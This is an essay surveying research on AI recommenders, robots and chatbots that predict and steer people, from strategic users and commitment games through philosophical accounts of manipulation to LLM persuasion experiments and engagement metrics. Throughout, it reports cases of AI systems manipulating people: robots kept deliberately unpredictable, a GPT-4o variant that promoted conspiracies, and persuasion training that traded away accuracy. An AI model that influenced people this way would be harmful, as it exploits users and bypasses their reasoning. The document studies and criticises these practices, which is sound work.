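Some users already treat their recommender as an opponent or partner in a game. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a naive user, who has a horizon of one step and responds to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable now, from a strategic user, who also considers how the response will affect later recommendations.

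To find out which kind people are, they built a music player and ran an experiment with 750 participants. They told half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would learn about people's taste in music. After a warm-up session, some participants read that the algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes, some read that it tracked listening time, and the rest got no details. These descriptions did not affect which songs the player offered.

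Participants who thought likes and dislikes counted used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time counted. Expecting recommendations also led people to press like or dislike 3.6 more times and to skip 3.0 more songs within five seconds. They spent less time on each song, as if giving up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster.

Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that describing what the algorithm tracks mattered most to participants who expected recommendations. They call this surprising, and it fits less well with the explanation that people press "like" to get better recommendations. Some participants may have just used the buttons that the instructions mentioned. That can't be the whole explanation, because those expecting recommendations also made more use of controls such as pause and back, which no description mentioned.

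In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use. The figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions, and the results varied widely between sessions. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated to get more punk, explaining, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Another avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that their feed wouldn't fill up with similar ones. A company that sees likes rise under a new algorithm therefore can't tell whether users are pleased with the recommendations or annoyed and trying to correct them.

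People also adapt their behavior to AI systems other than recommenders. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. According to an account from WashU, the researchers' university, participants who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair splits more often, even at a cost to themselves. They kept doing so after the researchers told them the training was over.

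Some users try to change what other people see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who chose whom to follow and what to share partly to counter the suppression of marginalised identities in other people's feeds. In the mathematical model of *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), users distort their ratings to benefit others, and no user ends up worse off.

When people and an AI system adapt to each other, the results can be ones that nobody planned. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. Users changed their behaviour, the recommender learned from the change, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended.

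### A better model is a better lever

Modeling people as players makes a system's predictions more realistic, but it also makes the system better at steering people. A small game shows how, with the system's payoff listed first in each cell and the user's second.

| | User plays Left | User plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **System plays Up** | 2, 3 | 4, 0 |
| **System plays Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The system earns more from Up whatever the user does. A user who expects Up plays Left, which gives her 3 instead of 0. If both choose at once, they settle on Up-Left.

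Now suppose the system can commit to a move first, and the user sees the commitment before she replies. Game theorists call this a leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game. If the system commits to Up, she plays Left and the system gets 2. If it commits to Down, she plays Right, because 1 is better than 0, and the system gets 3. The system therefore plays Down, which leaves it with 1 more than at Up-Left and her with 2 less.

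The system has not lied to her or changed her preferences, and her reply is rational. A path-specific objective that treats her preferences as delicate would therefore not prevent this. The system only needs to foresee her reply. A more solipsistic system, which assumed she would play Left whatever happened, would choose Up and leave her with 3.

The same foresight can help both the system and the user. Suppose the user's payoff for Down-Right is 4 instead of 1, and the other payoffs are unchanged. If both choose at the same time, the system still prefers Up, so they still end up at Up-Left, where the system gets 2 and the user gets 3. If the system commits to Down first, the user plays Right, and the system gets 3 and the user gets 4. When the two players have identical payoffs, as in an assistance game, the system can never gain by making the user worse off, so the danger comes from foresight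 combined with a conflict of interest.

Even in the friendlier version, the user's gain depends on what kind of commitment the system can make. Suppose it can commit to playing Down with probability $p$, and she knows $p$ but not which move will come up. Right earns her $4p$ on average and Left earns her $3(1-p)$, so she switches to Right once $p$ passes 3/7. If the system sets $p$ just above that point, it averages about 3.57, more than it gets from always playing Down. She averages about 1.71, less than the 4 she gets when the system always plays Down and less than the 3 she had when nobody committed to anything.

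### Robots that steer people

Roboticists have built robots that plan around people's responses and tested them on real participants. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) count a robot's policy as influential if it earns more reward than the robot's original policy would and makes the person behave differently. They first tested the standard method, which treats each encounter as a separate leader–follower game, with a simulated self-driving car. The car earned reward for slowing the human driver down without a collision.

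Each participant met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. At first the car often got people to yield. But they learned what it would do, and by the end the 45 online participants were choosing to pass it more often and the 10 people driving with a steering wheel were getting further along the road. Trivedi and colleagues predict that a system with a fixed model of people will fail in this way.

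Sagheb and colleagues responded by modelling the adaptation. Their robot keeps an estimate of the person's current strategy, $z$, such as aggressive or cautious driving, and of a second hidden variable, $\phi$, which governs how that strategy changes:

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

The robot's actions affect both variables, so it can plan how the person will respond many encounters later. Formally, this is a decision process in which the robot is the only decision-maker and the adapting person is again a hidden part of the state. A designer can therefore account for the person's adaptation without treating them as a player in any sense that would protect them.

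In one test, a drone and 11 participants repeatedly crossed paths in a room. The researchers let $\phi$ stand for the person's estimate of what the drone was trying to do, and added a reward for keeping that estimate uncertain. The drone then switched at random between yielding early and yielding late. Over 25 crossings, it spent significantly less time backing away than a drone using the standard method. In another test, 20 people drove beside a car running the fuller version, 30 times in each of two road settings. That car continued to slow them down or cross ahead of them, while the standard car lost its influence. Adding random noise to the standard car's steering and speed didn't work as well. Participants rated the more influential car harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more around it.

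The cost to participants is clearer in Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, where 30 people drove against three versions of a merging car, 20 times each. One version tried to be predictable and accommodating. Another tried to keep the driver uncertain about whether it would yield. The third switched to the uncertain style when too few of its recent merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to give way. Participants rated each on a scale from 1 to 7, with these median results:

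| Version of the car | Trust | Comfort | Tension or unease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The switching car held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one and lost less of their trust. But it still made people uneasy, and it worked partly by managing what they believed about it.

As drivers learned that the predictable car would give way, they increasingly refused to let it in. A self-driving car may need some influence over other drivers to merge at all, and a driver who never yields has no obvious right to the whole lane. In simulation, Mun and colleagues also tried a car that was assertive but predictable, and it did no better than the accommodating one. They conclude that unpredictability accounts for the better results. This is partly built into the simulation, since they programmed the simulated drivers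 to become cautious when uncertain, though the human drivers behaved similarly.

Teaching is the most benign use of these methods. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) consider people learning to control a robot arm remotely who misjudge, for example, how slowly it starts and stops. They use recordings of beginners to fit a model of how a person's beliefs about the arm change with experience. The robot then plans its movements to correct those beliefs quickly. In a user study, the method helped participants become better operators.

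The mathematics, however, is the same as in the troubling cases. The person's beliefs are part of the state, the way the person learns is part of the dynamics, and the robot acts to change those beliefs in whatever direction earns reward, so with a different reward the same robot could teach something false. Tian and colleagues also apply the framework to preferences and goals. They assume that the person plans as if the robot were exerting no force of its own, which suits someone who doesn't realise that the robot is guiding them.

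In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, robots steered people into revealing their goals. In a shared kitchen, this let the robot work out earlier which meal its partner was making. In hide-and-seek, it let the robot catch people sooner. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to individual users, says the risk of manipulation is greatest in long-term use, where small influences can add up.

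### Shaping another learner

Researchers who train several programs together have developed a version of this called opponent shaping. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters, $w_1$, to increase its payoff $V_1(w_1, w_2)$, and treats the other player's parameters, $w_2$, as fixed. A method called LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", takes into account that the other player is about to learn from the encounter. It increases

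$$V_1\big(w_1,\; w_2 + \Delta w_2(w_1)\big)$$

where $\Delta w_2$ is the other player's next update. The learner can thus choose its behaviour partly for what the other will learn from it. When two LOLA learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they can arrive at tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating as long as the other player does. Ordinary learners usually end up defecting.

LOLA requires knowledge of how its opponent learns and accounts for only the opponent's next update. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, avoid both limits. They trained two copies of a small language model to play repeated games against each other. The ordinary copy updated after every 20-round game. The other copy, the shaper, received a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games. Its training therefore favoured moves that increased its later rewards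 by changing how the ordinary copy played.

When two copies of an ordinary learner played the prisoner's dilemma, both learned to defect and earned an average of 1 per round. A shaper led its opponent into play that the shaper could exploit, both in this game and in two other competitive games, including one where any gain for one side is a loss for the other. In a stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate on the riskier option, shaping improved their combined results. The method was the same in each game, and the payoffs determined whether it helped the other player.

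The ordinary copy fits the description of a solipsistic learner because it treats its opponent as an unchanging part of the environment, which makes it exploitable. Trivedi and colleagues are right that this assumption hurts the learner. But correcting it in a commercial system while users remain unaware would make the users exploitable in the same way. The experiment provides little evidence about how far people can be shaped, because the opponent was a program whose learning rule the researchers had chosen.

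### Participation and institutions

Trivedi and colleagues argue that systems built to predict people's adaptations and plan around them would fail, because large deployments create unprecedented situations, people respond to the predictions themselves, and there are too many combinations of behaviour to model. The driving studies don't refute this, since they involved one robot and one person repeating a short task. But a person talking to a chatbot also interacts with it one-to-one and repeatedly, so that person's adaptation may be regular enough to exploit even if a whole society's response is not.

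Their other argument would apply even to a system with perfect foresight. In an open society, people accept consequential decisions partly because they can challenge them through recognised procedures, and a system that calculates everyone's response and imposes the result bypasses those procedures. Trivedi and colleagues want designers to treat institutions, such as reputation systems and bidding rules, as part of the design, and to prefer tools that widen people's options over tools that decide for them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, accepts that models of individual users bring a risk of psychological manipulation, but thinks it can be managed more simply, with safety limits common to all users.

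The commitment game shows why the choice of institution matters. Suppose a regulator fines the system whenever it plays Down. In the original game, a fine above 1 makes committing to Down worse for the system than staying at Up-Left. If the system can commit to a random rule, the fine has to exceed 5/3. In the friendlier game, the same fine blocks the move that would have helped both players. The regulator would have to know the user's payoffs to set the right fine.

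Giving the user a right of refusal requires less information. The system can commit only if she agrees, and otherwise both choose at once. In the original game she refuses, because Down would leave her with 1 instead of 3. In the friendlier game she accepts a firm commitment to Down, which gives her 4, and rejects the random rule, which would give her 1.71. This fits the reason Trivedi and colleagues give for open procedures, that they let affected people contribute what only they know. A right of refusal works only if she understands the rule she is agreeing to, whereas the most influential cars in the driving studies worked by keeping people unsure of what the car would do.

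## The view that people should be influenced only through reasons

A right of refusal protects a user only if she can tell what she is agreeing to and why she might not want it. Some philosophers apply a similar standard to all influence. They hold that a system may change what people believe, want or do only by giving them considerations they can weigh for themselves. This standard distinguishes a tutoring program from a feed that exploits users' insecurity, although the two look the same in a causal influence diagram if changing the user helps each system meet its objective.

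### Two attitudes towards a person

The contrast behind this view comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture on free will, *Freedom and Resentment*, which starts from everyday feelings. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt far more. Some excuses, such as "He didn't mean to", remove the resentment and leave the relationship as it was. Others, such as "He's only a child", are reasons to stop seeing him as someone to resent at all.

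In cases like the child's, people tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude. They see the other person as a subject for treatment, to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". He contrasts this with the participant attitude of people in a relationship with each other, where gratitude, resentment and forgiveness make sense. He writes that if we regard someone wholly objectively, we "can at most pretend to quarrel, or to reason, with him."

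Training a recommender on clicks comes close to taking the objective attitude toward its users, because training reinforces whatever gets a click. A chatbot trained this way might well produce arguments, but only because arguments had been rewarded, and it would produce flattery if flattery were rewarded more.

Strawson doesn't think the objective attitude is always wrong, even towards ordinary adults. People adopt it to guide policy, out of curiosity, or as a rest from the strains of involvement, though they can't keep it up for long. He also says the two attitudes can coexist, so the view allows a system to predict its users but restricts what it may do with the predictions.

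### What manipulation bypasses

Applying the restriction requires an account of what it is to respond to reasons. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the most developed one. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (1998), they say that, as a first approximation, a person controls an action when it issues from "the agent's own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism". The mechanism is whatever in the person actually produced the action.

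Fischer and Ravizza later require a moderate degree of responsiveness to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains this with a woman named Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz. She wouldn't stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, her behaviour would be too erratic to count as responding to reasons. But she doesn't have to respond to every good reason. If she were told that her mother had been hurt, she might keep dancing even while admitting that she ought to go. Fischer and Ravizza would call her receptive to this reason, because she recognises it, but not reactive to it, because she doesn't act on it.

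A recommender could interfere with either capacity. False news damages receptivity because the reader mistakes something for a reason. A feed that keeps someone scrolling at 2 a.m., when she knows she should be asleep, works against her reactivity.

The word "own" in their definition is meant to address manipulation. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines that someone brainwashes Beth overnight, without her knowledge, until her values match those of another woman, Ann. The next day the two act alike and for the same reasons, but Beth seems less free. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, this is because as she grew up, Ann came to accept responsibility for the way she makes decisions, while Beth's new way of deciding was forced on her. Critics reply that a more thorough manipulator could also produce the process by which someone comes to accept that responsibility. This objection matters for an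 AI system that talks to someone every day for years, because its influence on that person could closely resemble the process of growing up.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns when people are responsible for what they do. Concluding that others should not bypass people's reasoning requires a further argument. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) offers one. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. If she really had been, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it.

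Another argument, a practical one, is that a method that bypasses someone's judgement works equally well whether the person using it is right or wrong. If a training app tries to persuade Diana to exercise by explaining how it would help her bad back, she can reply that her doctor has told her to rest. If the app shames her into exercising, she may never consider her doctor's advice.

A strict version of the view would forbid too much. The philosopher Robert Noggle gives the example of someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will feel sad enough to give the children's suffering its proper weight. The vivid detail helps the listener appreciate a reason to donate, though it is not itself a reason. A workable rule has to allow appeals to emotion that fit the facts.

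### A recommender has no attitudes

Strawson's distinction concerns attitudes, and a recommender presumably has none. Most definitions of manipulation have a similar problem because they require an intention. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, explains why philosophers usually include this requirement. Alice has been scrolling through photos of her friends' parties and feels insecure about her quiet evenings. Her friend Brandon, who knows nothing about this, messages her to suggest a concert, and she says yes. Her mood has distorted her decision, but Brandon hasn't manipulated her. Now suppose the invitation is an advertisement, which an algorithm placed after the photos because people like Alice tend to click at that point. This seems worse, but it's hard to say who intended it.

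Graff considers three candidates. The first is the company, but philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions of their own, and companies control their public statements too carefully for outsiders to infer much from them. The second is the staff, but perhaps no individual foresaw the effect on people like Alice. The third is the algorithm, but attributing intentions to it is even more controversial.

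One could still hold the designers to Strawson's standard, since they do have attitudes. They chose to reward clicks, and they could have asked whether users would accept the methods that training was likely to find. Elizabeth Cargile Williams, in the Blog of the APA's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), thinks this approach fits only some cases. A supermarket checkout that keeps accusing her of theft fairly directly reflects the company's wish to prevent losses. ChatGPT's output depends less directly on what its creators put in, so she seems to be reacting at least partly to ChatGPT itself.

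*Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) argues that how a user feels treated matters morally whether or not the system can intend offence. One example is a fitness app that congratulates someone on taking zero steps. The paper's standard is respect, which includes supporting people's need to feel autonomous, competent and socially valued. Skilful manipulation is harder to identify by this standard than insults are, because it may feel pleasant.

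#### Function and indifference to reasons

Another answer appeals to function instead of intention. Pepp and colleagues, whom Graff discusses, propose that a behaviour is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in a certain way. Brandon would have sent his message whatever mood Alice was in, but the advertisement appeared when it did because that timing works on people like her.

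In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence that is directed at some goal and whose method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm fits this definition because it selects videos that keep people watching, regardless of whether a video, such as an extremist one, gives anyone a good reason to watch it.

In the main rival definition, from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), online manipulation is covert influence that exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can happen in the open. For example, a father who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees exactly what he is doing, but still feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.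 If Klenk is right, telling users how a system influences them won't always stop the influence from being manipulative.

Klenk's definition has the opposite weakness because it covers so much. It includes a recommender that suggests a film because the user will probably love it, since the recommender doesn't choose the film in order to reveal reasons. Klenk acknowledges the danger of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative, and suggests comparing the method a system used with the one it would have used if it had aimed to reveal reasons.

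Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to renew a music subscription. A reply chosen to inform her might give the price, mention that she has hardly used the service since March, and warn that she would lose her playlists by cancelling. A reply chosen to get renewals might mention only the playlists. If she asked for a film recommendation, both ways of choosing a reply could lead to the same suggestion, so comparing their results helps to set harmless cases aside.

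#### Autonomy in place of manipulation

Graff would drop the question of whether the influence counts as manipulation. On the "autonomy risk view", influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. This makes the wrong a kind of negligence, like exposing people to asbestos. We can blame whoever exposed them without proving that the asbestos caused a particular cancer.

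In Graff's account, autonomy requires both being able to act for good reasons and making choices that fit one's broader commitments. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. The concert advertisement may give her a good reason to go out, and one night out does no harm. But if the platform detects her insecurity every evening and shows her another event, she may never learn French, even though she had a reason for each choice. Graff argues that algorithms trained for engagement are especially likely to have this effect, because they can detect passing moods from behaviour and their reward does not discourage them from exploiting those moods.

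This answer is the most useful one for a regulator, because the regulator doesn't have to establish what anyone intended. But it needs evidence of the risk, and Graff offers the examples mainly as illustrations. Graff cites research on social media and self-esteem in support, but describes it as somewhat inconclusive.

### Turning the view into design

The most direct way to apply this view is to limit how a system may influence people, and some AI developers have published rules that do this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) allows them to change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts.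 These rules come close to Klenk's ideal, but they describe intended behaviour, and a model may learn to behave differently if its training also rewards users' reactions.

Disclosure is a second option. In an example Graff describes, Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature attributes an advertisement for bath bombs to the user's interest in personal care. The explanation doesn't cover why the advertisement appeared at that moment, which was the troubling part of Alice's case.

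Vague explanations can also mislead. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with conservative religious content, mostly because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her relatives. An explanation that the content is popular with "users like you" would not have corrected her mistake, because it leaves out how those users resemble her.

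Reasoning with someone also requires that they can respond with reasons of their own. Williams holds that participant attitudes belong in relationships where both sides can contest and shape the norms that bind them. A recommender that gave perfect explanations but was unaffected by any objection would not meet this condition, so users need some way for their own reasons to influence the system.

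#### Feeds that follow requests

Clicks are poor evidence of those reasons. Just as the record didn't show why two students had clicked on the same articles, it doesn't show whether someone who stopped on a video enjoyed it or thinks such videos are a waste of time. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, who let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Though they weren't paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them to the end, which suggests that people often use their phones in ways they don't want to.

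Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users say what they want in ordinary language, such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". When CTRL-Rec scores an item $i$ for a user $u$, it starts from a weighted sum of predicted reactions and other signals $f_k$, much like RecoMind's, and adds a term for the user's request $r$:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\, v(u,i,r)$$

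Here $v$ estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item, given the request. A language model could judge this directly, but not for billions of items on every request. Carroll and colleagues therefore collected 220,000 such judgements about films and trained a model to imitate them using much less compute. This makes it practical for a request to affect which items the system retrieves, as well as how it orders them.

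In a simulated test, a program tried to make one person's film recommendations resemble another's. It could use filters for genre and decade, with or without written requests. Adding requests closed roughly 30% to 45% of the gap that the filters had left. The researchers then asked 19 users of the film site Letterboxd to try both versions for eight minutes each. The ratings are averages on a seven-point scale:

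| | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not statistically significant. The result is encouraging because users gained control without a visible loss of engagement, but a study of 19 film enthusiasts could easily miss a modest loss. The participants were also there to try the controls. Brown notes that many users of existing platforms ignore theirs, though better ones might attract more use.

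CTRL-Rec doesn't remove the incentive to change people, because the old engagement terms remain in the score and the platform chooses how much the user's request counts. The new term is safer because it scores each item against what the user has asked for, with no reward for changing what they ask for next. Training the whole system to maximise satisfaction with requests over several months would create the same incentive again, since the system could score higher by encouraging requests that are easy to satisfy.

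Requests can also go out of date. "Never recommend me war movies" is a commitment like the one made by the woman who told her assistant to refuse her fast food, and the system has to decide what to do when the user changes her mind. Brown adds that people sometimes learn about themselves from things they would never have requested. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. Brown suggests that a system could mention such a pattern and ask whether the user wants more, which would let her accept or reject an inference that would otherwise be hidden from her.

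### When reasons become a tactic

Experiments suggest that people respond to evidence, so a chatbot allowed to use only reasons could still influence them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the chatbot's claims and found 99.2% true and none false.

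In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the chatbot's instructions to find out what caused the effect. The effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without facts and evidence. This supports the idea that the participants were responding to reasons, even on a subject where many people assume reasons are useless.

But the same ability can also lead people to believe falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. A version without safeguards raised belief in the theory about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling the ordinary version to use only accurate information greatly reduced how well it promoted conspiracy theories, which is good evidence that limits on the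 means of influence can work.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade people in political discussions with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with checkable claims. One training method used a reward model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

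People can reasonably be moved by a large amount of evidence if most of it is true. But nobody can check twenty claims in the middle of a conversation, so a system rewarded for changing minds can earn reward by offering claims that only look like reasons. Strawson's phrase about pretending to reason fits this case well.

A system can mislead people by choosing which true claims to tell them, so a ban on false claims would not be enough. Suppose there are ten facts about a phone contract. Five favour signing, and each of these doubles the odds a customer gives to the contract being a good deal. Each of the other five halves them. A customer who starts undecided, at 50%, and hears all ten will still be at 50%. If the chatbot tells her only the five favourable facts, her odds rise to 32 to 1, or about 97%. Every statement is true, and she responds sensibly to each one. If she knew that the chatbot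 was leaving out the drawbacks, and that most contracts have about five points in their favour, hearing these five would barely change her estimate. Disclosure would therefore help her, though it did not help Janice.

The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a harder case, which Klenk discusses. A politician gives voters good arguments, but only because she calculates that they will win her the election. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating the voters, since she would switch to another method if it worked better. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, the voters' own reasoning may be working properly. Both judgements seem right, because the first is about how the politician chooses her method and the second is about how the voters reason. A voter she persuades has no distorted belief, but he is lucky, and only for as long as good arguments remain the most effective method.

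A chatbot rewarded for agreement is in the politician's position. If users check its claims and punish bad arguments, training may favour good ones. If users are tired, trusting or lonely, other methods may earn more reward. A rule about which methods the chatbot can use blocks only those the rule's writers thought of, and the reward still favours any they missed. This pressure would ease if the reward didn't depend on which way the user decides. A company could, for example, reward the phone-contract chatbot for how well customers can afterwards state the case for and against signing. The chatbot would then still be rewarded for changing what customers know, but not for making a sale.

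## Do recommender systems in use steer what people want?

Companies already reward recommenders for users' reactions, so a system in use may have learned to change people in ways that raise its reward. Arguments about whether any has done so often fail to separate three claims. The influence claim is that feeds change people's preferences. The payoff claim is that these changes raise the recommender's reward. The learning claim is that a recommender has learned to change people because doing so raises its reward.

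| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Influence | People randomly given different feeds have different preferences afterwards |
| Payoff | When everyone then gets the same feed, the people whose preferences changed bring in more reward |
| Learning | The system would recommend different things if it had trained on users whose preferences it couldn't affect |

A feed might make people so gloomy that they leave, in which case its influence would hurt the company. Or a feed might make people more partisan, and partisans might click more, without the algorithm having learned that connection. The algorithm would then show extreme posts only because people already click on them, as reallyeli suggested.

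### What platforms reward now

X scores each post in its main feed by predicting how likely the user is to engage with it in various ways, then adding the predictions with different weights. The company released the code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 the predictions covered ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and staying on it for at least two minutes.

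A formula like this scores only the user's next reaction. But companies choose between versions of a recommender by testing them on random groups of users, and those tests use longer-term measures. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with about 400 million daily users, mainly measures time spent in the app and a seven-day retention score, according to its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). The report treats gains of 0.1% in time spent and 0.01% in retention as statistically significant. In a one-week test, the company's recommender, trained partly by reinforcement learning, raised time spent in the main app by 0.54% and in a lighter version by 1.24%.

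*SWIM* (2026) reports that a newer method of choosing between candidate lists of videos increased the time users spent on Kuaishou by 0.351%. Users average more than two hours a day on the app, so the increase is about 25 seconds a day for each user, or 2.8 million hours a day in total if everyone got the new version.

Some systems also plan ahead when they choose what to show. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system that uses reinforcement learning to increase the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a video-maker. In a test on 20% of users in the last two months of 2024, it raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which the paper attributes to stronger relationships between users and video-makers. A viewer's attachment to a video-maker is itself a preference,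 so this system can increase its reward by changing what people want. But the gain could still come from introducing viewers to people whose videos they would have liked anyway.

YouTube had explored longer horizons earlier. At Pinterest, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) rewards recommendations for later engagement and tests the results for three to four weeks. It tracks "successful sessions" partly because this measure correlates with the number of days people return.

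The tests therefore last from a week to about two months, and the selection effect that Krueger and colleagues found could favour influence that improves results within that time.

Court records show that Meta has also closely tracked the time people spend on its platforms. At a social media addiction trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, jurors saw "milestones" for Instagram that projected average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied that these reflected an effort to maximise scrolling and called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. Jurors also saw an old email in which he aimed to raise time spent by 12% over three years. Good Morning America quotes his reply, "we changed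 that", and KVIA reports his testimony that Meta now focuses on "utility and value". Managers' targets can influence which versions of an algorithm a company keeps, even though they are not the algorithm's reward.

### What a different feed does to people

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds in place of ranked ones. The users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. As Milli and colleagues note, the experiment found no significant effect on affective polarisation, the hostility people feel towards the opposing party.

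*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feeds of the treated group. Such posts made up 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude, including polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure. An effect of that size would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile.

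Recommender systems affect moods more easily. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 Twitter users each rate two sets of posts: the first ten that the platform's ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The ranked posts left users 0.27 standard deviations angrier than the recent posts did, and feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. Users also wanted the ranked political posts less than the recent political posts, though they slightly preferred the ranked posts overall.

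Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the posts each user most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Letting people choose may therefore make a feed less angry while also showing them fewer opposing views.

These ratings are immediate reactions to single posts, and Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether ranking has lasting effects on attitudes. The ratings therefore can't show that recommenders optimised for engagement "produce polarization as a byproduct of success", a claim for which Trivedi and colleagues cite this study and one other.

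Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, measured attitudes as well as moods. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which flagged posts that expressed partisan hostility, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. The extension moved flagged posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. After a week, people who had seen fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

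In short surveys inside the feed, anger also fell by about five points out of 100 and sadness by about four when hostile posts moved down. In the survey after the experiment, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in mood. They did find the change in warmth towards the other party in that survey, but did not track it further.

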